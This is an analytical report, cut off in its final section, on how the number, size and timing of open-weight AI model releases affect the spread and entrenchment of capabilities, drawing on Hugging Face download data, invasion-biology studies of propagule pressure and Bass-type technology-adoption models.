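# How release patterns of open-weight models affect the spread and entrenchment of AI capabilities

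## What is an open-weight release, and when has a capability become entrenched?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and then run without asking the developer. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can therefore watch for misuse and ban accounts, as CBS News explained in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The publisher of open weights often has no way of knowing who runs them or for what.

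Most open-weight releases pass through Hugging Face, a company whose website, the Hub, lets anyone upload or download models. By December 2026 the Hub held more than three million public models, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Developers use the Hub very differently. The Chinese company Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that it had published more than 460 models in its Qwen family. Moonshot, also Chinese, publishes almost nothing below 70 billion parameters, according to the summary of Hugging Face's August 2026 report in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

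A release pattern is the set of choices a developer makes about how many models to publish, in what sizes, how often, when, and for which communities. A community here is a group of users with shared tools, needs or language. The question is whether an ability's spread and how hard it becomes to remove depend mostly on the release pattern or on other things, such as how good the model is. If the pattern matters, someone who wants a useful ability to reach speakers of a small language can plan for it, and a government worried about a dangerous ability has some idea which releases to watch.

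Open source requires more than open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. The Initiative, a non-profit, argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that without data and code, the original developer's decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model. The distinction matters less for studying how capabilities spread, because the weights alone are enough to run, copy and alter a model.

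### From published weights to a working application

One example is Llama 3, which Meta published in April 2024. Its smaller version has 8 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the weights take up about 16 gigabytes, which is too much for the graphics cards in most home computers. Llama 3 became a base model, meaning a published model that other people modify to make new versions. A published model made from another is called a derivative.

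A fine-tuned version has been trained further on a smaller set of examples for a particular use, such as medical questions or conversation in Vietnamese. Retraining all 8 billion parameters takes a lot of memory, so many people instead train an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that changes what the base model does when the two are loaded together. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps each large table of weights W fixed and trains two smaller tables, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, together they hold 131,072, less than one percent as many.

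An adapter is useless without its base model, so the beginners' guide *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) tells publishers to name the exact base model and revision. Publishers can also add the adapter's correction to the base weights and upload the result as one full-sized model. People call this a merged model, but they also use the term for a blend of two or more models.

A repackaged copy is the same model in another form. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. At four bits per weight, Llama 3 shrinks from 16 gigabytes to a little over 4 and fits on an ordinary laptop, with some loss of quality. Hobbyists usually save such copies as GGUF files, the format read by llama.cpp, a free program for running models on personal computers.

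After Llama 3 came out, a contributor uploaded a copy in GGUF format to the community account of LM Studio, a desktop program for chatting with models offline. An LM Studio user could download that copy once and use it for months, and a programmer could connect the same file to a note-taking tool or a help desk. Hugging Face counted these downloads on the copy's page, not on Meta's. The copy's page also had no label linking it to Llama 3 at first. Hugging Face staff member julien-c asked for one in June 2024, in *Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*.

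### Four stages

"Spread" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them often gets offered as evidence for another. Four stages are worth keeping apart:

- A model or capability is available once anyone can download the weights.
- It reaches adoption when people in some community actually use it.
- It reaches establishment when use in that community continues without further releases by the original source.
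- It reaches entrenchment when established use survives the withdrawal of the original release, or an attempt to displace it.

Many models never get past the first stage. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish making a model available from making it accessible, which also requires hardware, usable software and a fit with what people need. They illustrate the hardware barrier with Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model in the same family as the 8-billion-parameter one. Anyone could download it, but few could run it at home, because even a compressed version needs graphics processors costing at least $200,000.

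Adoption of an open model is often brief. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that engagement tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. An observer could not tell from a model's launch figures whether it would keep its users.

Entrenchment is the hardest stage to observe because someone must first try to remove the capability. Removal can work for closed models. On 12 June 2026, a US export order obliged Anthropic to stop serving its model Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. The company could not check nationality in real time, so every user lost access, as @IT recounted in *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026). Such an order would not remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Those copies keep the model available, but its capabilities are entrenched only if people continue to use it.

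Whether a model is established depends on which community is considered, as Llama shows. Meta's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). Newer models had replaced Llama among OpenRouter's customers. Yet over much the same period, Llama kept about a tenth of all new derivatives on the Hub, even though Meta released few models. Llama therefore looks established among people who build on models, and perhaps even entrenched, since strong competitors had arrived by then. These figures cover the whole Llama family, so Llama 3's own persistence is an inference from them.

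### The model, the tools and the capability

The definition also has to specify what becomes entrenched. This can be a particular model, the tools that people built around it, or the capability itself, and these do not always become entrenched together.

Llama 3 gave many people a general chat assistant that somebody other than its developer could run. It was not the first to offer this capability; the French company Mistral's models were popular before it. As Llama's traffic faded, open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) grew from about a third in late 2025 to more than half by mid-2026, according to the Mozilla figures that @IT reports. Growing use of the capability despite Llama's decline is good evidence that it is established. Whether it is entrenched is less certain, because it has held up against competition from closed models,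 but nobody has tried to withdraw every open chat model at once.

Tools can outlast models too. Someone who swaps Llama 3 for a Qwen model can keep LM Studio, the GGUF format and most of the code that connects them to an application. The AI Wire notes that the number of Hub repositories (a repository is the folder and page that hold one upload) declaring the GGUF library grew by 464% in seven months of 2026, and that llama.cpp came to support models of up to roughly 2.8 trillion parameters. Durable tools probably make any single model easier to replace and, for the same reason, make the capability harder to remove, since users who lose one model can switch to another with little work.

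Conversely, a tool can keep an old model in circulation. The developers of vLLM, a program for serving models on large machines, load a small Meta model called OPT-125M in their automated tests. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that downloads of the model continue although hardly anyone uses it for anything else.

### What the measures count

Downloads are the most common measure of adoption. Hugging Face counts every request for certain marker files in a repository as one download, according to its *Models Download Stats*. For many models, the marker is a short settings file called config.json. The count includes HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching it, so a program can add to the total without transferring any weights. The standard figures also include repeat downloads by the same user, according to Hugging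 Face's *Publisher Analytics*. Test software, bots and servers that restart often can inflate the count.

Longpre and colleagues, who had access to internal logs, counted at most one download per user per day. Because automated traffic accumulates on old models, for some analyses they also excluded downloads made more than a year after a model's creation. This cutoff is sensible for measuring current popularity, but it is a problem for measuring entrenchment because it also removes long-lived real use. Many downloads are of old models. Thirteen of the Hub's 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and The AI Wire reports 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for one of the older models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model used in text search. Some of those downloads must come from working search engines, but it is impossible to tell how many from the public count.

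The totals are also unstable. In June 2026, a user who took daily snapshots reported that the "all-time" count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro had dropped from 6.69 million to 6.00 million in five days (*downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, Hugging Face forum). Staff called it a known issue. Estimates of how many models are used at all differ even more. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in August 2025. A year later, Hugging Face's own figures showed that 85.6% of 2.96 million models had fewer than 200, which leaves only about 426,000 with at least that many. A model's lifetime downloads should not fall, so growth in the number of models cannot explain the gap. Either the counting rules differ or many models have disappeared.

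Download counts also omit much of a model's use. @IT reports that the payments company Stripe handles 50 million calls a day on open models it hosts itself, and according to Red Hat (2026), Airbnb's chief executive has said the company runs Qwen in production. Either company could have started from a single download. Lambert and Brand add that cloud providers keep their own stored copies, and that much traffic goes through other platforms such as ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart to the Hub. Copies passed privately between machines leave no public record.

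Derivative counts are a closer measure of commitment, because making a derivative takes some effort. But the link from a derivative to its base model usually depends on a label in the uploader's description. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists four relations (fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantised copy), and many uploaders fill in nothing. When the Hub held about 887,000 models, only 38% had a base model listed, according to Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer*. Some of the rest were original models with no parent, and others were unlabelled descendants. Counts also depend on what qualifies as a derivative. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged "Qwen". In August it counted 151,448, a figure quoted by Constellation Research, while Alibaba told Fortune that there were over 300,000. A derivative also shows only that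 someone built on the model, and it may have no users.

Tokens served by hosting companies are the closest measure of actual use, because each token means that a model ran, but the public data are limited. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand only the ten busiest open models for each month, so Meta's fall to "zero" means that no Llama model made the top ten. Some people were surely still using Llama. Longpre and colleagues distrust the source altogether, because OpenRouter's customers are a narrow group and its figures favour models that have no other hosted service. Lambert and Brand in effect reply that all the usage data they could find correlate strongly with downloads. That correlation supports broad rankings, but it is much weaker evidence about a single model late in its life, when the measures disagree, as they do for Llama.

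Most people care most about applications, but nobody keeps a register of them. Surveys fill part of the gap. @IT reports that in one by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers who were adding AI features used open models, but only 51% of teams using open models had reached production, compared with 63% of those using closed models. Such surveys treat open models as a group and rarely identify which model a product depends on or whether the team could replace it quickly.

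### Releases, uses and cause

The number of releases is a poor measure of spread or entrenchment. Hugging Face advises publishers to put compressed versions in separate repositories, so one model and five compressed versions of it can appear as six uploads without any increase in users. Other people also upload versions of popular models. The AI Wire reports that Qwen's own team published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models. Hugging Face acknowledges that small models dominate total downloads partly because developers release many more of them.

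Better counting would still leave the problem of cause. Good models attract users, and they also attract releases, because developers extend a family that is doing well and volunteers repackage what people ask for. Suppose that adoption A depends on the number of releases R and on quality Q, so that A = cR + bQ plus unrelated noise. The number of interest is c, the effect of one more release on a model of given quality. An analyst who has no measure of quality and fits a straight line to A and R will get a slope of

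c + b × Cov(R, Q) / Var(R)

where Cov(R, Q) is the covariance, which is positive if better models tend to have more releases, and Var(R) is the variance of the number of releases. With b positive as well, the line slopes upward even if c is zero and extra releases do nothing.

Adjusting for benchmark scores helps, but perhaps not enough. Lambert and Brand observe that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because users tend to choose whatever is best. If so, a difference in quality too small for benchmarks to detect could still attract many users, and an analyst would mistakenly attribute their adoption to the releases. Even when releases come before adoption, they may not have caused it, because a developer who expects a model to succeed may prepare more versions of it in advance.

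## What does invasion biology say about the number and size of introductions?

Ecologists also have trouble establishing cause, since people often release more of a species that is already doing well. But ecologists can run experiments, putting a known number of beetles into a box on a known schedule and counting the survivors months later. They have worked out when the number of releases should matter, though their findings may not carry over to AI models.

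Most introduced populations disappear within a few generations. *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations* puts the share that establish at about 10% for invasive weeds and up to 30% for conservation programmes and for species released to control pests.

A propagule is whatever can found a new population, such as a seed, an egg or a pair of birds. Propagule size is the number of individuals in one introduction, and propagule number is the number of separate introductions. Propagule pressure combines the two, and biologists often measure it as the total number of individuals released. By that measure, freeing 100 starlings in one morning exerts the same propagule pressure as freeing ten each spring for a decade. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) uses these definitions. A population is established once it sustains itself,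 whether or not it spreads.

### When only the total matters

Suppose that each founder starts a family line, and that the line dies out with probability e whatever happens to the others. A group of N founders fails only if all N lines die out, which has probability e^N. After n such introductions there are nN lines, and the probability that at least one survives is

1 − e^(nN)

The formula depends only on the product nN. With e = 0.95, ten founders have a 40% chance of establishing, and 100 founders have a 99.4% chance whether they arrive together or in ten groups of ten.

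Duncan (2016), in *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success*, starts from the same formula for a single release. The formula assumes that founders neither help nor harm each other, and that every founder has the same prospects wherever and whenever it arrives. Both assumptions are often false. Large releases do better if founders need each other, while many releases do better if founders have almost no chance of establishing in some places or years.

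### When founders need each other

An Allee effect, named after the ecologist W. C. Allee, occurs when each individual's success falls because the population is small. *Pushed Beyond the Brink* (Roth and Schreiber, 2014) lists common causes, including predators that can eat a large share of a small group and a shortage of mates. It models a female's chance of finding a mate as x/(h + x), where x is the density of males and h is the density at which half the females succeed. If h is 10, a female has a 90% chance when male density is 90 and a 9% chance when it is 1.

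When the effect is strong there is a critical size below which a population shrinks on average. Wittmann, Gabriel and Metzler (2013), in *Genetic diversity in introduced populations with Allee effect*, model it by setting the average number of surviving offspring per individual at

exp[r(1 − N/K)(1 − a/N)]

where N is now the current population, K is the number the site can support, a is the critical size and r sets the speed of growth. One of their main examples has K = 1,000, a = 50 and r = 0.1. A population of 100 then grows by about 5% per generation, while a population of ten shrinks by about a third. So one release of 100 has good prospects, and ten isolated releases of ten will probably all fail, although the total is the same.

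The spacing of releases also matters. Leaving chance aside, if ten more individuals arrive every generation, they add to what remains of the earlier groups, and the population passes 50 with the seventh release. If the groups arrive five generations apart, each has almost died out before the next arrives, so the population never builds up.

By chance, a few extra births can carry a small group past the critical size, and with enough attempts this will eventually happen. Wittmann, Gabriel and Metzler note that most failed introductions go unnoticed while the rare successes are studied, so a record of successes alone would make small releases look more promising than they are. Fluctuating conditions can also help a small group. In Roth and Schreiber's mate-finding model, they improve the odds of a population that starts below the critical size, because it might get an unusually good run, but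 worsen the odds of one that starts above it.

### When some conditions are hopeless

Now drop the threshold and suppose instead that each introduction has a probability g of meeting conditions in which nothing survives. It might land in the wrong climate or arrive just before a drought. One introduction fails if conditions are hopeless, or if they are fine and every line dies out anyway, so its probability of failure is g + (1 − g)e^N. If conditions are independent from one introduction to the next, the probability that at least one of n succeeds is

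1 − [g + (1 − g)e^N]^n

Splitting the founders now helps. With e = 0.95 and g = 0.5, 100 founders fare as follows:

| Releases | Founders in each | Chance of establishment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.92 |

A single release, however large, has at most a 0.50 chance of establishing, because half the time it lands where it cannot survive. Most of the gain from dividing it into separate releases comes from the first few splits. Simberloff (2009), in *Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions*, makes the general point that larger introductions mainly protect against bad luck in individual births and deaths, while more numerous introductions mainly protect against bad conditions.

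The advantage depends on the groups succeeding or failing independently. If all ten go to the same place and it is permanently unsuitable, they all fail together, and the chance of success falls back to 0.50. Conditions that persist only for a while have a similar but weaker effect. Haccou and Serra (2021), in *Establishment versus population growth in spatio-temporally varying environments*, review earlier models in which repeated introductions did worse when good and bad spells lasted longer. In their own model, which adds a second location, long spells helped when the two locations varied separately and hurt when they varied together.

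Haccou and Serra also point out that if introductions never stop and each has some chance of working, one will eventually succeed. The useful measure is then the hazard rate, the chance that an invasion succeeds in the current generation given that none has succeeded before. In the example above, each release of ten has about a 20% chance, so on average the first success comes on the fifth release. Smaller or rarer releases would delay establishment but not prevent it.

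Conditions at the release site can matter more than the number of animals released, as with dung beetles in Australia. Between 1969 and 1984 the national research agency, CSIRO, released imported beetles across the continent to break down cattle dung. Duncan analysed two of the species. For one of them, *Onthophagus gazella*, CSIRO made 293 recorded introductions of between 53 and 7,380 beetles, and 223 established. The number of beetles released barely predicted which introductions succeeded, but the average temperature in the wettest quarter of the year predicted it very well: all 37 introductions at sites below 15°C failed, and all 172 at sites above 25°C succeeded. The number released could make a difference only in a narrow band between those temperatures.

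For *Onitis alexis*, by contrast, 46 of 98 introductions established, and larger groups were more likely to establish. Conditions were mediocre nearly everywhere, and a single beetle's line had an average survival chance of about 0.0019. With that chance, the simple formula gives a group of 100 beetles a 17% chance of establishing and a group of 1,000 an 85% chance.

To fit both species, Duncan let the survival chance p of a founder's line vary between releases, following a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β). The probability of establishment becomes 1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function. For *O. gazella*, the best-fitting curve had one peak near 0 and another near 1, so the cruder model, in which a site is either good or hopeless, was roughly right. The beetle data can't test for Allee effects, because CSIRO released very few small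 groups.

Variation between sites also makes Allee effects hard to see in historical records. *Quantifying invasion risk* (Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues, 2014) shows that this variation lowers the success rate of large groups in particular, because extra founders don't help at a site where the species can't establish. Allee effects lower the success rate of small groups, so in a data set with both, success could rise gently with group size and neither effect would be visible.

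### The evidence across species

Cassey and colleagues pooled 96 relationships between propagule pressure and establishment from 56 studies published between 1986 and 2016. The mean effect, measured as a transformed correlation, was 0.47 (95% credible interval 0.34 to 0.59), which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.44. The effect was weaker in plants than in animals, perhaps because many plants can reproduce without a partner.

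Studies that adjusted for other variables also found weaker effects. This may be because the number released partly reflects something else, such as how fast a species breeds, but Cassey and colleagues caution that adding variables to a model also tends to shrink an estimate for purely statistical reasons. The effect was similar whether the evidence came from experiments, historical records or proxies for the number released, such as how many nineteenth-century sales catalogues listed a plant. The agreement with experiments is the best reason to think that the historical correlation is at least partly causal, because in an experiment the researcher decides how many founders to release.

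In the eleven experiments that supplied raw data, a tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment by 11.1 (95% credible interval 7.0 to 18.5). For example, if ten founders had a 25% chance of establishing, 100 would have about a 79% chance. The chance rose most steeply between 10 and 100 founders, then levelled off. Cassey and colleagues therefore advise authorities who want to keep a species out to cut releases to single figures, or preferably to zero. *Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success* reports a similar levelling off in a computer model of a plant community, where raising introductions to 100 individuals a year did not increase the number of successful invasions.

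The meta-analysis found no detectable difference between propagule number and propagule size in how strongly they correlate with success, but this is weak evidence that they matter equally. Only 14 relationships concerned the number of introductions, against 56 for the number of individuals. The meta-analysis also compared correlations from different studies, so it cannot show what happens when someone divides the same 100 founders differently. Cassey and colleagues excluded studies of how far a species later spread, so their result is about establishment and provides little evidence about later spread.

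### The dispute over bird introductions

Much of the historical evidence comes from birds, because nineteenth-century settlers kept records of what they released. In *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, Moulton and Cropper (2019) examined 832 introductions from a published database and argued that these records do not support the usual conclusion.

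Their most serious objection is that high propagule pressure may result from successful establishment rather than cause it. The database usually gives one total for each species and place, summed over many years. Hunters and game managers often released more birds where a population already existed, to have more to shoot, and the total may include these later releases. The total for the common pheasant exceeds four million, more than were needed to establish the species.

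Moulton and Cropper first looked at the 227 introductions of two to ten birds, reasoning that numbers should matter most when groups are tiny, and found no trend. They then sorted all 832 introductions into 38 size classes and found no significant relationship between the number of birds released and the success rate in each class. An ordinary regression on the individual introductions did give a significant positive slope, but they dismissed it because it lumps together so many species, places and periods.

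Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, re-analysed the same 832 introductions and found that the number of birds released had a clear effect on success. They did not repeat the test on two to ten birds, because success is low across that whole range and finding no trend there would be unsurprising. When they widened the range to 2–49 birds, the effect reappeared. In the test on 38 classes, Moulton and Cropper had not correctly handled differences in precision between classes, some of which held only four introductions while one held 227. For the largest class, with 64 successes, the true 95% interval runs from 23% to 34%, but Moulton and Cropper's graph showed one from below zero to almost 100%. With the proper weights, the same 38 classes gave a slope nearly four times its standard error.

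Even without a regression, the success rate mostly rises with the number of birds released. Combining Moulton and Cropper's classes gives a rate of 28% for up to ten birds, 34% for 11 to 100, 51% for 101 to about 1,000, and 40% above that. Game birds probably explain much of the drop above 1,000, because people released them in large numbers and they establish less readily than other birds released in the same numbers. When Blackburn and colleagues allowed for the type of bird and the location, the slope almost tripled, from 0.33 to 0.96.

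They answered the objection about later releases mainly by citing their earlier work, which had found that early success did not consistently lead people to release more birds, and that the number of birds released still predicted success when they were all released at once. That answer is reasonable, and experiments do not have this problem. Moulton and Cropper's claim that the data show no relationship between the number released and success does not hold up.

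Their broader criticism, that biologists overrate numbers compared with species and location, is better supported. They cite earlier work on 17 game bird species released in the continental United States. Thirteen of these always failed there, but ten of those 13 succeeded elsewhere. In Blackburn and colleagues' own model, the number of founders accounted for about 12.5% of the variation in outcomes, and adding the type of bird and the location raised this to 48%. Blackburn and colleagues accept that unsuitable locations are a major cause of failure, and say only that propagule pressure is the strongest single variable among many.

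The size of the bird effect supports the same conclusion. In the simplest model, the odds of success are (1/e)^N − 1, so ten times as many founders must multiply the odds by at least ten. The laboratory figure of 11.1 is close to that minimum, but the adjusted slope for birds corresponds to a factor of only 2.6. The slope cannot be this shallow if every founder has an equal and independent chance. A mixture of good and hopeless sites can produce it, and errors in the old records would also flatten the slope.

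### Dividing the same total

We can't tell from the bird data whether ten releases of ten birds are more likely to establish a population than one release of 100, because introductions with more releases usually involved more birds in total. Testing this requires an experiment that holds the total number released fixed.

Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018), in *Parsing propagule pressure*, varied the number and size of introductions of red flour beetles while keeping the planned total at 20 per population. They founded 842 populations in small boxes of corn flour, a poor food for beetles used to wheat. They released the beetles all at once, ten in each of two generations, five in each of four, or four in each of five. After seven generations, about 98% of the populations on the five-release schedule were alive, compared with about 80% of those on the schedules of one or two releases.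 Of the 602 populations with more than one release, 104 died out and were restarted by later arrivals, one of them three times.

The comparison after seven generations is not quite fair, though, because the populations with a single release had gone seven generations without help, while those with five releases had received beetles much more recently. Koontz and colleagues also checked each population three generations after its last release. The schedule of five releases still had the highest survival, at 99%, but it was no longer statistically distinguishable from a single release of 20. Two releases of ten did worst, at 92%. Much of the survival advantage therefore came from continuing to top the populations up, rather than from making them able to survive alone. With this timing, more releases still tended to produce larger populations.

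A larger animal, the shrimp-like crustacean *Hemimysis anomala*, gave the opposite result. In *Strength in size not numbers*, Sinclair and Arnott introduced it into 108 outdoor tanks, either in a single batch or in two or four weekly batches. Populations from single large introductions survived more often and reached higher numbers. Sinclair and Arnott conclude that for sexually reproducing species, limiting the size of each introduction can be the most effective control.

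Flour beetles also reproduce sexually, so sexual reproduction alone cannot explain why the two experiments disagree. A more likely explanation is that the female beetles had generally mated before they arrived, so a single female could restart an empty box. Sinclair and Arnott used only females that were not carrying young, which still had to find a male in a 200-litre tank. If this explanation is right, the crustaceans faced an Allee effect that the beetles avoided by mating beforehand. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

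Simulation results differ in similar ways. Koontz and colleagues' review of earlier work describes a model by Drolet and Locke in which several small introductions did best until the modellers added an Allee effect, which favoured fewer, larger ones. It also describes a simulation of bird introductions in which one large release always did best, even when conditions fluctuated wildly.

*Decomposing propagule pressure* (Wittmann, Metzler and colleagues, 2014) gives the most general account of when frequent small introductions work better than rare large ones. It compares the two while holding constant the average number of individuals arriving per unit of time. If the population grows on average at every stage, frequent small introductions lead to faster invasion. If it shrinks on average, at every stage or only at some, rare large introductions are faster. A population that shrinks on average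 needs a chance increase to get through, and bunching the arrivals makes such an increase more likely because it makes the population's size more variable. A population that grows on average does not need this variability. In many of the cases where either size or frequency mattered more, the total number of individuals introduced (size multiplied by frequency) still predicted success better than either did alone, so the total is a sensible starting point when the growth rate is unknown.

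Koontz and colleagues estimated that their boxes could support only about 14 beetles, fewer than the 20 they put in, so the populations would grow at some sizes and shrink at others. Under the rule, large releases should then do better, and they did in the simulation when the researchers measured survival three generations after the last release. The real beetles did not show this pattern. The researchers suspect genetics made the difference, because new arrivals can relieve inbreeding and keep a struggling population alive long enough to adapt to its new food. Their simulation included neither inbreeding nor adaptation.

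All of these experiments and most of the models put newcomers where no close competitor lived. *Ecological and genetic effects of introduced species on their native competitors* (Wittmann, Hutzenthaler and colleagues, 2012) modelled a habitat that a native species already fills, with newcomers arriving one at a time. The more strongly the two species compete, the more introductions it takes before the newcomer establishes. But stronger competition also means that an established newcomer drives out the native species sooner. The native species therefore disappeared fastest when competition was moderate.

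## What do models of technology adoption predict about the number and timing of releases?

People often choose software because they have heard good reports of it. Researchers in marketing and sociology have built models of adoption around this influence. Some models treat the population as a single group and predict how fast a product spreads. Others represent who knows whom, and in these a useful product can fail completely because its first users were poorly placed in the network.

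### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed the best-known model in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on eleven consumer products. He assumed that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many people have bought already. Let m be the number of people who will ever adopt, and F the fraction of them who have done so by time t. Each person who has not yet adopted does so at the rate p + qF. The constant p stands for outside influence, such as advertising or news coverage, which works from the first day. The constant q stands for imitation, which grows as adopters accumulate. Since a fraction 1 − F has yet to adopt,

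dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

and the solution that starts from F = 0 is

F(t) = [1 − e^(−(p+q)t)] / [1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t)]

At launch there is nobody to imitate, so new adopters arrive at the rate pm. Imitation then speeds things up until too few people remain to be persuaded. The total traces an S-curve. When q is larger than p, the number of new adopters per period peaks at

t* = ln(q/p)/(p + q)

as Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of such models, explain. When p is larger than q, adoption is fastest on the first day and declines from there.

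Researchers have fitted the model and related models to many products. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) compared 213 applications. The averages people usually quote are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, with time in years, which put the peak about 6.2 years after launch. Doubling p to 0.06 brings the peak forward to about 4.2 years and leaves m unchanged.

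For an open-weight release, p would reflect the influence of the launch announcement and a place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, and q would reflect the influence of tutorials and recommendations from colleagues. Another release that only brings the same model more attention raises p. A version that runs on a laptop, or that handles Vietnamese well, raises m because it suits people who had no use for the original. The table shows the number of adopters when m starts at 100,000 and a developer either doubles p or raises m by half.

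| Years since launch | p = 0.03, m = 100,000 | p = 0.06, m = 100,000 | p = 0.03, m = 150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,500 | 16,100 | 12,800 |
| 5 | 33,100 | 52,300 | 49,700 |
| 10 | 81,300 | 91,600 | 121,900 |
| 20 | 99,600 | 99,900 | 149,400 |

For more than five years, publicity produces more adopters than versions for new users do, although it does not increase the eventual total. Open-weight models spread in weeks or months instead of years, but publicity would still lead at first and fall behind later. An analyst who compared releases by their launch figures would therefore tend to overrate publicity and underrate versions for new users.

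Langrené and colleagues describe two relevant extensions of the Bass model. In a 1994 version, Bass and his co-authors multiplied the adoption rate by a factor that reflects price changes and other marketing variables. If that factor is always 2, adoption takes half the time, but the same m people adopt. Another version, for products that cross borders, gives each country its own ceiling m and makes p and q depend on national characteristics. This is probably the closest analogue to releasing an AI model into several communities, since hobby artists and security testers may have different values of m, p and q.

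The basic equation can't describe failure, though. As long as p is above zero, everyone in m eventually adopts, and nobody ever stops. One of the extensions in the survey adds a loss term for people who give the product up. Leaving out its random part, the equation becomes

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) − μF

where F is now the fraction currently using the product and μ is the rate at which users quit. To test for establishment, set p to zero, as if the releases had stopped. Use then settles at 1 − μ/q if q exceeds μ, and dies out otherwise. With q = 0.38 and μ = 0.2, about 47% of potential users remain. With μ = 0.5 nobody does, yet for as long as outside promotion continues at p = 0.03, some 15% would be using the product at any time. Steady use during a run of releases is therefore weak evidence of establishment.

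On this account, more releases bring users sooner, but use survives only if users recruit others faster than they leave (q > μ). The number of releases does not appear in that condition. A release could still affect survival by changing q or μ, for example if it comes with tools that make the model easier to recommend or harder to give up.

### Successive generations

Developers rarely publish one model and stop. John Norton and Frank Bass extended the model to products that replace one another in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*, published in 1987. Let F₁ and F₂ be the Bass fractions for two generations, each counted from its own launch, let m₁ be the potential users of the first generation, and let m₂ be the extra people whom only the second can attract. If each user counts once, the numbers of users are

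first generation: m₁F₁(1 − F₂)

second generation: F₂(m₂ + m₁F₁)

The second generation takes a growing share of the first one's users and adds some of its own. Suppose m₁ is 100,000, m₂ is 50,000, the second generation arrives five years after the first, and both have the average p and q. Ten years after the first launch, the older generation has about 54,400 users and the newer one 43,500. After twenty years, the older has 2,800 and the newer 145,400.

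The two lines add up to m₁F₁ + m₂F₂, so every user who leaves the old generation moves to the new one. A capability can therefore spread steadily while each model that provides it falls out of use, as seems to have happened to Llama on OpenRouter. The sum also implies that a new generation that attracts no new users (m₂ = 0) adds nothing to the total. If that is right, a developer who publishes frequent upgrades for the same users mostly moves them from one model to the next.

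The Norton–Bass equations assume that everyone will eventually upgrade, so they cannot represent the entrenchment of any single model. The heavy downloads of models from 2022 suggest that some users do not upgrade, even allowing for automated traffic. *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* notes that the original equations also do not distinguish people who switch from the old product from people who skip it and start with the new one. This distinction matters when a model is removed, because only people who have already built something around it, such as a help desk, have work to redo.

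*Timing, diffusion, and substitution of successive generations of technological innovations* (Mahajan and Muller, 1996) uses a similar model to derive a timing rule called "now or at maturity". Under this rule, a firm should launch the next generation either as soon as it is ready or when the current one has nearly run its course. Mahajan and Muller applied the rule to IBM's mainframe computers and concluded that the company had introduced two families of them too late. The better option depends on profit margins, how much the firm discounts later income, and the relative size of the two markets. A company that gives weights away makes its money elsewhere, for instance by renting out computers, so the rule is little help in deciding when it should release models. The rule is even less help in finding the timing that would spread a capability furthest, because it wasn't designed for that purpose.

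### When one recommendation is not enough

In the Bass model, each user makes every non-user slightly more likely to adopt, by the same amount. In Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model, a person adopts once a certain number of others have done so. The standard illustration is a group of 100 people in which one adopts unprompted, one needs to see a single adopter, one needs to see two, and so on up to 99. Each adoption triggers the next until all 100 have adopted. If the person who needed one adopter needs two instead, the first person adopts and nobody follows. The two groups differ only in one person's threshold, and a survey of average enthusiasm would not reveal the difference.

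In 2007, the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy studied how adoption spreads when people respond only to their own contacts. In a simple contagion, such as a cold or a piece of news, one adopting contact is enough to pass it on, while a complex contagion requires two or more.

In a hypothetical ring of 100 people, numbered in order, each person knows the two nearest people on either side and adopts once two of these four neighbours have. If persons 1 and 2 start, persons 3 and 100 each know both of them and adopt in the first round. Person 4 then knows two adopters (2 and 3), and adoption spreads in both directions, adding two people per round, until everyone has adopted after 49 rounds. If persons 1 and 51 start instead, nobody else ever adopts, because nobody knows both of them.

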